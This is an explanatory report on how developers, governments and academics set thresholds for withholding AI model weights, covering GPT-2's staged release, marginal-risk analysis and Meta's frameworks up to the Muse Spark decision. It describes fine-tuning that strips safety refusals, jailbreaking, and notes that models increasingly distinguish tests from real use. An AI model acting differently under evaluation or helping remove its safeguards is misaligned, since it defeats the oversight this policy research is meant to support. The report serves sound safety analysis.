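# Where AI developers, governments and academics draw the line for withholding model weights

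## What it means to withhold weights, and what a threshold has to specify

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the examples. GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, which OpenAI set by training the model to predict the next word across 40 gigabytes of internet text. Training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

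Some developers publish their models' weights and others withhold them. Developers, governments and academics have each tried to state when a developer should withhold weights. Their answers differ partly because they disagree about danger and partly because they measure different things under similar names.

### Open-weight models, hosted models and the options between

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A hosted model runs only as its developer's service. Users send text through an app or a programming interface and get text back, and the developer can monitor what they do, change the model or cut them off. Withholding weights means not publishing them. A developer can do that and still sell the public access to the model, as Anthropic does with Claude.

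People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither the training data nor the training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and some developers add conditions of use. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models fall short on both counts. The distinction matters less for danger than one might expect, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights but not the training data, and a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions an allegation that people in China put Meta's models to military use although the licence forbade it.

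One option between the two is to let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Some developers do this, and OpenAI has offered it for GPT-5. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, typically on a much smaller set of examples. It can teach a model legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also remove a behavior that the developer trained in.

Another option is staged release, in which a developer either publishes small versions of a model first and larger ones later, or widens access to a single model step by step. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, took the second approach with GLM-5.3. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access to a broader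 group of users and through the programming interface, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A developer can also stop short of publishing the weights and instead give auditors and selected researchers access to them, or let approved users download them. These arrangements work only if nobody leaks the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before the planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

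Withholding weights prevents some beneficial uses, which is why anyone needs a rule for when to do it. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. A hospital or bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending its records to anyone else. Security teams can adapt a model to search their own systems for flaws, and developers with little money can build on a model they couldn't afford to train.

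### The common ground

Safeguards are meant to keep a model from helping with harm. Some operate outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, or staff who monitor accounts. Others are in the weights, most importantly the refusals that a developer trains into the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards that are in them.

Participants in the debate agree that nobody can recall published weights and that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. A small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, as Tse and colleagues note, and an attacker doesn't have to collect the examples because the model will write them if prompted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research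 Priorities* (2026) gives both facts as the reason countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models.

The implications of these facts are less settled. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, so the first people able to abuse them are well-resourced ones. Hosted models can be abused too, since customers have used hosted fine-tuning to override safeguards. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering harmful material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful skills. However, a user can still give the model the missing information while it runs, for instance through a search tool.

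### Why developers began to write thresholds down

GPT-2 was an early public case of a developer withholding a language model's weights for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) cites worries about misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers) and withheld the full model. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

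OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in stages. In May it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with outside partners. It published the 774-million-parameter version in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the staging was meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits between releases.

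By the end OpenAI had evidence both for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 models to produce propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and a survey by Cornell University found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already out. OpenAI released the full model. It had named the factors it was weighing, such as ease of use and the likelihood that others would replicate the model, but had not said what level of any factor would have made it refuse. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the decision, though they could follow the reasoning afterwards.

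A written threshold is supposed to fix that. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to state in it the thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's severe risks "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds of their own.

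The Seoul text mentions weights only where the companies promise to guard unreleased ones against theft and insiders. Each company could decide whether publishing weights calls for a stricter threshold than selling access to a hosted model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve of the frameworks that followed and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to check later whether it had done it. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. Nothing required the companies to agree with each other either, and Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one developer could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

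### Four questions for any release line

Suppose a developer announces that it will not publish the weights of any model that "can break into computer networks". (The developer, the rule and all the numbers that follow are invented.) The rule sounds firm, but it does not settle a single case until the developer has answered four questions:

1. What does it measure?
2. In what state does it measure the model, as shipped or after hostile fine-tuning?
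3. Against which baseline does it compare the result?
4. What does it do when a model crosses the line?

To answer the first, the developer might build twenty practice networks like those of small firms and count how many the model breaks into on its own. A limit of, say, ten networks in this test would be a capability threshold. The developer might instead recruit beginners, give half of them the model, and count how many more networks they break into than the other half. This would measure uplift, the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task. Or it could estimate the damage that criminals would do with the model in a year. People care most about the damage, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate reliably. The capability test is easy to repeat, though on its own it is weak evidence of real-world harm. The Seoul signatories allowed thresholds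 based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, provided that someone could assess whether a model had breached them.

A threshold also has to specify the state of the model being tested. As shipped, the invented model refuses most of the requests and breaks into two of the twenty networks. After the developer's engineers spend two weeks removing the refusals and training it on hacking, it breaks into twelve. With a limit of ten, the developer could publish the weights based on the first result but not the second. The first result may be the relevant one for a hosted model, since the safeguards stay in place and the developer can react when they fail, but relying on it is hard to defend for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from the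 weights, because ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

A threshold that tests a model "after hostile fine-tuning" also has to specify how skilled and well funded the attacker is assumed to be. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the developer's own. The last group matters even though most users belong to the first, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download. Stripping safeguards can also take little effort. Some safeguards try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and researchers have broken state-of-the-art versions by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

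The baseline is what an attacker could already use without the new model. If the best model that anyone can already download breaks into eleven networks when stripped in the same way, and free hacking tools without AI break into three, then the new model's twelve is an increase of one over the first baseline or nine over the second. Academic defenders of open models have built a method on this comparison, which they call marginal risk. A threshold with a vague baseline is nearly impossible to interpret. Meta's first framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and the Center for AI Policy (2025), in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework*, asked whether a model still does so if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same.

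A baseline can also shift as new versions are released. In the Cornell survey of GPT-2, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version OpenAI had published in August and 6.07 for the one from May. OpenAI counted the small increase over the August version in favour of release, but the increase over the May version is more than four times as large. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. Defences change too, and for Tse and colleagues, whether a capability crosses the line depends on how well society can absorb the harm at the time of release.

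Finally, a threshold has to specify what the developer will do if a model crosses it. The developer may delay publication until it has better safeguards, withhold the weights and offer a hosted model, or stop developing the model. These commitments are very different, and the word "release" tends to obscure the difference because some people use it for publishing weights and others for any kind of public access. Tse and colleagues sort the consequences by colour. A developer may publish a "green" model in full, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards. It releases a "yellow" model in stages or to restricted groups, and suspends release of a "red" one. They add that if a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer has no remedy left and others must limit the damage. The developer therefore has to test the model before publishing the weights, and has to guess at future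 fine-tuning techniques, which people will be able to use on the weights for as long as copies exist.

With all four answers filled in, the invented rule is roughly that the developer will not publish a model's weights if, after two weeks of hostile fine-tuning by the developer's own engineers, the model breaks into at least five more of the twenty practice networks than the best downloadable model does after the same treatment. The developer will instead offer the model only as a hosted service and test again in six months. It may release the weights of the model that broke into twelve networks, because the best downloadable model already breaks into eleven. If it used free tools without AI as the baseline instead, it would have to withhold the same model on the same test results.

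## Marginal risk: the test proposed by academic defenders of open models

In the invented hacking example, whether the model could be released depended on which baseline its test results were compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) is the best-known attempt to make that comparison systematic. It proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. (A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to many uses.) Most of the 25 authors worked at universities, especially Princeton and Stanford, and a few worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

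Academic defenders of open models complained that warnings about these models often showed only that a model could help with something harmful. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. They therefore asked how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. In a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they call an MIT study that left out this comparison a "cautionary tale".

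### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time. For spear phishing, meaning scam emails tailored to the victim, the six steps look roughly like this:

1. **Threat identification.** Say who would send the emails, what skills and money they have, and how they would use the model.
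2. **Existing risk without open models.** Establish how much harm spear phishing already does.
3. **Existing defences without open models.** Find out how much of it spam filters, operating systems and the law already stop.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show that open models let scammers do something new or get past those defences. A filter may catch a scam email equally well whether a person or a model wrote it.
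5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Ask how defenders will respond, perhaps with better filters that themselves use open models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

For the baseline in the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues allow either the world as it is or a more restricted release, such as a hosted model. An analyst who compares against a hosted model has to check how well its safeguards work.

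### What the authors found, and what they concluded

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to score seven earlier studies, one for each common kind of misuse. The studies of spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and bioweapons offered no evidence of marginal risk, and those of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual sexual images offered some. Only a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. As a baseline for measuring any later surge, they reported that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also traced most of the computer-generated images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion models and reviewed the possible defences and their weaknesses.

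The bioweapons study by Gopal and colleagues had the typical gaps. It clearly described the threat that people without training might obtain and create a pandemic pathogen, but it didn't compare the model's help with what the same people could find online, or examine whether jailbreaking a closed model would have helped them as much. It also left out existing controls on buying the raw materials. Kapoor and colleagues point to two experiments from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't establish on its own that open models increase the danger.

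They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had other tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for non-consensual sexual images, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how large the marginal risk is.

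These judgements apply to the models of early 2024. The judgement about cybersecurity assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence won't shift dramatically. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports of criminals and other malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed. Several developers have also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Neither observation isolates the effect of open weights, but both are reasons to redo the 2024 analysis before relying on it.

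Kapoor and colleagues concluded that, for most kinds of misuse, there was too little evidence to tell how much risk open models add. They did not say that open models are safe or that developers should always publish weights. They called their method "not a complete framework for making release decisions" because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, or cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which an AI system takes over.

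They advised governments to fund independent research, and to consider further measures if it showed significant marginal risk. Even then, their example of such a measure is strengthening the targets of attack. They did find considerable risk in the case of sexual images, but thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, since many run on a phone or a laptop. They preferred a crackdown on versions that people had tailored for abuse. They don't name a level of marginal risk at which a developer should withhold weights.

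The advice from academic defenders of open models puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, also relied on marginal risk when it decided in 2024 not to restrict weights for now.

### One model, two baselines

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | baseline]

E[harm | release] is the average harm if the developer publishes the weights, counting each possible outcome in proportion to its probability. E[harm | baseline] is the same average for the situation chosen for comparison.

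In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year. With web search alone, 1.0% succeed. With existing open models, 1.4% succeed, and with a new open model, 1.5% would. If the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same, harm is proportional to the success rate, so we can compare the rates directly.

The new model's marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points compared with web search, or five more successful attacks a year. Compared with existing open models, it is 0.1 points, or one more successful attack a year. A developer that tolerates up to 0.2 points can therefore publish the weights only if it uses existing open models as the baseline.

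Both comparisons are valid. The 0.5-point difference includes the effect of models that other developers have already published, which this developer can't undo. The 0.1-point difference is the effect of the developer's own decision, provided that attackers can get and use the existing models.

The harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Suppose the new model is so easy to use that another 1,000 people try the attack. At a success rate of 1.5%, there would be 30 successful attacks a year, compared with 14 before. A test that measured only the success rate would still show an increase of 0.1 percentage points. This is partly why the first of the six steps covers who the attackers are as well as what the model can do.

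### The drifting baseline

Suppose developers publish ten models in a row, each raising the success rate by 0.1 points, and each developer compares its model with the best open model available at the time.

| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous open model | Increase over the open models at the start (1.4%) | Increase over web search (1.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
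| Second | 1.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tenth | 2.4% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

All ten releases pass a limit of 0.2 points, but together they raise the success rate from 1.4% to 2.4%. If the developers had kept the 1.4% baseline throughout, the third release would have failed.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. It says companies or regulators must decide how much risk is tolerable before they start measuring marginal risk. With a ceiling of 2.0% on the success rate in the example, the first six releases pass and the seventh fails.

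One good reply from defenders of the marginal test is that defences improve between releases. If companies fix the flaws that the third model is good at finding, the success rate may fall before the fourth one appears, and the ten increases won't add up to a full point. Kapoor and colleagues include this in their fifth step. It is a reason to measure again at each release, but it doesn't show that the total will stay level. Tse and colleagues leave open whether defences can improve faster than open models.

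Another reply is that the method doesn't require a moving baseline. Kapoor and colleagues permit hypothetical baselines, so an analyst could keep using the 1.4%. But they don't say when an analyst should do this, and a developer that wants to publish a model's weights has a reason to choose the most recent comparison.

The reply I find hardest to dismiss on the merits would be the one about who is deciding.

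A developer deciding alone whether to withhold the tenth model should count only the 0.1-point increase it would prevent, because attackers would still have the ninth. A government setting one rule for all ten developers should count the whole point, because its rule can prevent all of it. A fixed ceiling also requires the developer of the seventh model to withhold its weights, even though that model adds no more risk than each of the six before it.

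### Evidence that arrives after release

A second objection, from Özcan and colleagues, is that without systematic testing beforehand, people may learn that a model was dangerous only after its developer has published it and someone has misused it. They don't accept the lack of a catastrophe to date as evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma," in which a government that acts early may impose useless rules and one that waits may allow serious harm.

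Evidence of marginal risk can arrive too late for withholding weights to help much, as it did with image generators. Kapoor and colleagues could show considerable marginal risk for non-consensual sexual images because people had spent two years making them with open models. By then, withholding the next image model would have done little for the victims.

A developer can assess marginal risk before anyone is harmed. It can run an uplift study before release, or fine-tune its own model for harm and compare the result with existing open models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Kapoor and colleagues call for this kind of research, with realistic attackers and an explicit baseline.

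Few developers seem to measure marginal risk. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025 and found that only gpt-oss came with a report of tests after deliberate tampering. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't calculate marginal risk from unpublished results. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes even well-designed pre-release tests less reliable. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the tools a model can use or the form of release changes materially.

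### Harms too rare to measure

Small differences are very hard to detect. In the invented example, researchers would need about 224,000 people in each of two groups, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.4% and 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 7,700 in each to detect the difference between 1.5% and the 1.0% for web search. Nobody could realistically run the larger trial, and a smaller one would probably show no significant difference whether or not the model had made attacks more likely.

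The problem is worse for catastrophes, because there is no success rate to observe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, and that such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The marginal risk is 100 expected deaths a year, yet almost every year would pass without one, with or without the release.

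Researchers can get around part of this by testing the steps that lead to the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend focusing on bottleneck capabilities, the abilities that most directly determine whether an attack can work. If a model doubles the share of beginners who complete one necessary laboratory step, and changes nothing else, it doubles the chance of the whole attack. A trial of feasible size could detect the increase in that share, but someone would still have to estimate the original chance of the attack to calculate the expected deaths.

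Kapoor and colleagues also warn against testing the wrong step. A lack of information may not be what stops a would-be bioterrorist. If so, a model that supplies information adds little risk, and governments would do better to guard later steps. They offer no answer for unforeseen dangers, which they say will require other methods.

### How scholars have revised the test

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the comparison with a baseline and adds to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) divides the baseline by type of attacker, since withholding a model may stop an amateur but make no difference to a group with a good substitute. It recommends that a developer estimate how likely each type of attacker is to get the capability with and without the release, consider extreme scenarios separately, and state in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new weights from abroad or a sharp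 fall in running costs. It lists "no weight release" as an option, but its table of evidence doesn't show which results should lead to that option.

Özcan and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers who want to open a model. They would have developers do so only when credible evidence shows that someone can effectively mitigate the model's risks. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, see no established case for restricting a model when the evidence is missing.

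Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which most models could remain open to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues leave it to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, to decide when a model moves from one tier to the next. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

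Casper and colleagues are interested in what would make tiers and safeguards work technically. Their 22 authors include four who also signed the 2024 paper, as well as Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the cyberattack study that it had scored as incomplete. They describe 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern intermediate forms of release:

- A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest. Attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and researchers don't yet know how hard that would be for a large model.
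- A developer could tie the model to particular secure hardware, which many users wouldn't have.
- A developer could publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a frontier model.

Casper and colleagues propose these as stages on the way to full release, but they have less to offer for full release itself. When independent teams attacked the most tamper-resistant models, the defences held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars.

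They also don't specify when weights should be withheld. They say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. They also say that some models might enable acute misuse if published, even with safeguards, and that keeping other models closed might concentrate power or hold back science. This is more open to withholding than one might expect, given that some of them also wrote the 2024 paper, but it doesn't commit them to a position on any particular model.

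The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets no point at which weights should be withheld, and its conclusion states that it is "not prescriptive about what should be done". Tse and colleagues cite it for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The 2025 edition said that someone must first set a tolerable level of risk, but it didn't say what that level should be.

Tse and colleagues come closest to naming a point at which developers should withhold weights. They use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. An open model that exceeds the best closed ones gets the most scrutiny, one that matches them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter checks. To decide whether a developer should class a model as "red" and suspend its release, they use lines from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. These lines describe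 unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and they apply however little the model adds to what is already available.

They think an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They leave how much lower to an overall judgement, but ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated effect of past releases has moved the threshold.

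## Uplift thresholds: Meta's frameworks and its choice to keep Muse Spark closed

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but after signing the Seoul commitments it had to state what would make it stop releasing weights. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 (Meta, 2025) does so. Unlike the marginal-risk test, the framework defines levels of risk (moderate, high and critical) and ties each to a decision about release.

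### Six outcomes to prevent

Meta began with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. A catastrophe counts only if Meta can trace a plausible path to it, if the harm would be devastating and either immediate or beyond repair, and if nobody could bring it about with existing tools. Version 1.1 of the framework lists six:

- A model breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.
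- A model finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them.
- A model runs long scams on such a scale that they do widespread economic damage.
- People with low or moderate skills obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

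Meta can't test for catastrophes directly, so for each one it describes at least one "threat scenario," an essential part of the path to that catastrophe. For software flaws, the scenario is that a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and does so either quickly or for much less than the black-market price. Meta reasons that if the model can't do this, an essential barrier is still in place. Meta does not publish the detailed steps of its scenarios.

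### Moderate, high and critical

Meta may release a model it rates moderate-risk, meaning that the model gives no "significant uplift" towards any threat scenario. A high-risk model gives significant uplift, which Meta defines as significantly improving performance on key tasks needed for a catastrophe, but doesn't let anyone carry out a whole scenario. Meta won't release a high-risk model, and instead limits access to a core research team and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.

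Meta rates a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a whole scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta then stops development, restricts the model to a small number of experts, and investigates whether any other barrier remains between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and reassesses the model, whose rating can then drop to high. This is reasonable, because someone who can complete one part of an attack can't necessarily complete the rest. But it also lets Meta change the critical threshold after a model has crossed it.

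The framework sets no numerical threshold for significant uplift. Meta explains in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts consider the evidence for each model, and senior managers approve the final assessment. An outsider with all of Meta's test results still could not work out which level a model belongs to.

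### The baseline in "uniquely enable"

Meta calls a model uniquely enabling if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model, so the judgment depends on what other models can do. Suppose Meta trains a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. The model is critical if no other model can do this. But if a rival had published an equally good model a month earlier, attackers could use that one and the scenario would occur anyway, so Meta's model would not be critical, even though it would be just as dangerous.

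The model could fall past the high level to moderate, where Meta may publish the weights. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, and it counts "existing AI models" among these. If the comparison group uses the rival's model, Meta's model provides hardly any uplift and belongs at the moderate level. Both lines therefore drift as other developers release models. Meta doesn't discuss such a case, and its managers could judge it differently, but they could publish the weights under these definitions.

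### Too high, or too vague

Critics objected to both the height and the wording of the thresholds. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold for the cyber outcomes "very high" and the commitment "very high-level". The first complaint is reasonable, because Meta's network scenario requires a fully patched target with state-of-the-art protection, and many hospitals and small firms lack such protection. A model that could break into thousands of them would do great damage without completing the scenario.

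The post also finds Meta's example mitigations unpromising: fine-tuning, filters against misuse, sanctions screening with geographic blocking, and staged release. Once the weights are public, only the fine-tuning is left, and users can reverse it.

Under Meta's definition, a model doesn't "uniquely" enable a threat if attackers have a substitute for it, which at least settles the Center for AI Policy's question about vagueness.

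In its framework, Meta defends high thresholds by arguing that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, so a developer that judged models by ability alone would overstate the risk and hold back harmless models with enormous benefits. Meta defends the thresholds' vagueness by saying that reliable metrics don't exist yet. This second defence is less convincing, because a company can publish provisional numbers and revise them, as Meta did fourteen months later.

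### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant uplift: do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute: deploy only once mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate |
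| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk: stop development | Uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk, or further development could itself substantially contribute: develop only with adequate mitigations |
| What counts as a new danger | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources if general-purpose AI is left out |
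| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Those likely to exceed Meta's own or the leading models in a risk domain, or to equal one that Meta has already found dangerous; also any trained with at least 10^26 operations |

The biggest change is from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute". To uniquely enable an outcome, a model had to be the essential controlling factor, but to substantially contribute, it only has to be a material factor. Two equally capable models can both be material factors, so a rival's release of a comparable model no longer rules out a high rating for Meta's.

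Meta also changed the baseline, although its list of key changes doesn't mention this. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an AI-run attack with black-market prices. In 2026 it compares the cost with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a series of open releases can't make the next one look harmless. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the comparison group may use existing AI models. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and Meta doesn't say which one takes priority.

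The rules for each risk level changed less than their labels suggest. At the high level, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations", but Meta could already release such a model in 2025 after reducing its risk to moderate, and it still has to reduce the risk that far. The rule for the critical level loosened more. It used to require Meta to stop and then look for mitigations, and it now lets Meta continue if it has validated them.

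The network scenario now covers targets with typical security, which answers part of the complaint about hospitals and small firms, though the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also added loss of control, which it defines as people permanently losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. For now it tests whether it could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in operation, either of which could begin a loss of control. Meta thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including purely internal use, in which case withholding weights would do little to prevent it. Meta is still studying nuclear and radiological risks and the control of physical machines such as drones, and has set no thresholds for them.

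Some thresholds are now numerical. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives a model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Having ten tries makes 75% easy to reach. If the exercises were equally hard and the tries independent, a model with a 13% chance of success on each try would reach it, since 1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75.

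A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta won't deploy it in that form before running harder tests. To confirm the rating, it would be enough for the model to complete one attack on a realistic corporate network in ten tries without setting off standard alarms, or to produce a working exploit of a critical flaw in popular software. Meta offers these as examples, not a fixed list, but an outsider could check a result against them, which is impossible with the term "significant uplift".

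### Whether open release has a rule of its own

Meta sets no separate threshold for open release, but it assumes a wider range of attackers when testing open models. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published the day after the framework, Meta says the same standards apply to open models, models behind a programming interface and closed models. For a closed deployment, it considers people who try to trick the model through its interface. For an open one, it also considers people who can train the model further, and it commits to training the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities.

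The same model can therefore get different ratings for different kinds of release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves 68% of the simple hacking exercises in its best category with the tools available to a hosted user, and 79% after Meta fine-tunes it for hacking. Meta could rate the hosted version moderate immediately, but would have to treat the open-weight version as high until the harder tests were complete.

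Mitigations make an even larger difference. As an example of what it would accept, Meta cites BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could support biological weapons. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under every attack in a typical set. A hosted model with good filters can pass, but an open-weight model's safeguards have to withstand retraining, which refusals alone are unlikely to do. A model rated high risk before mitigations should therefore stay hosted unless Meta can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights or make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Meta never states this rule, but it follows from its commitments.

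### The Muse Spark decision

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, was also the first test of the new framework. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. In the same week, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

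Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. The high rating is precautionary because Meta could not rule out that the model, deployed without mitigations, would substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

In biology, Muse Spark scored 54.4 on practical problems in molecular biology, 49.7 in virology and 55.7 on human pathogens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.9, 49.5 and 63.0. Meta describes performance on this kind of laboratory troubleshooting as substantially above human experts. It also tested what it calls bottlenecks, abilities that could directly help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent, and compared the results with three open models that it doesn't name:

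| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

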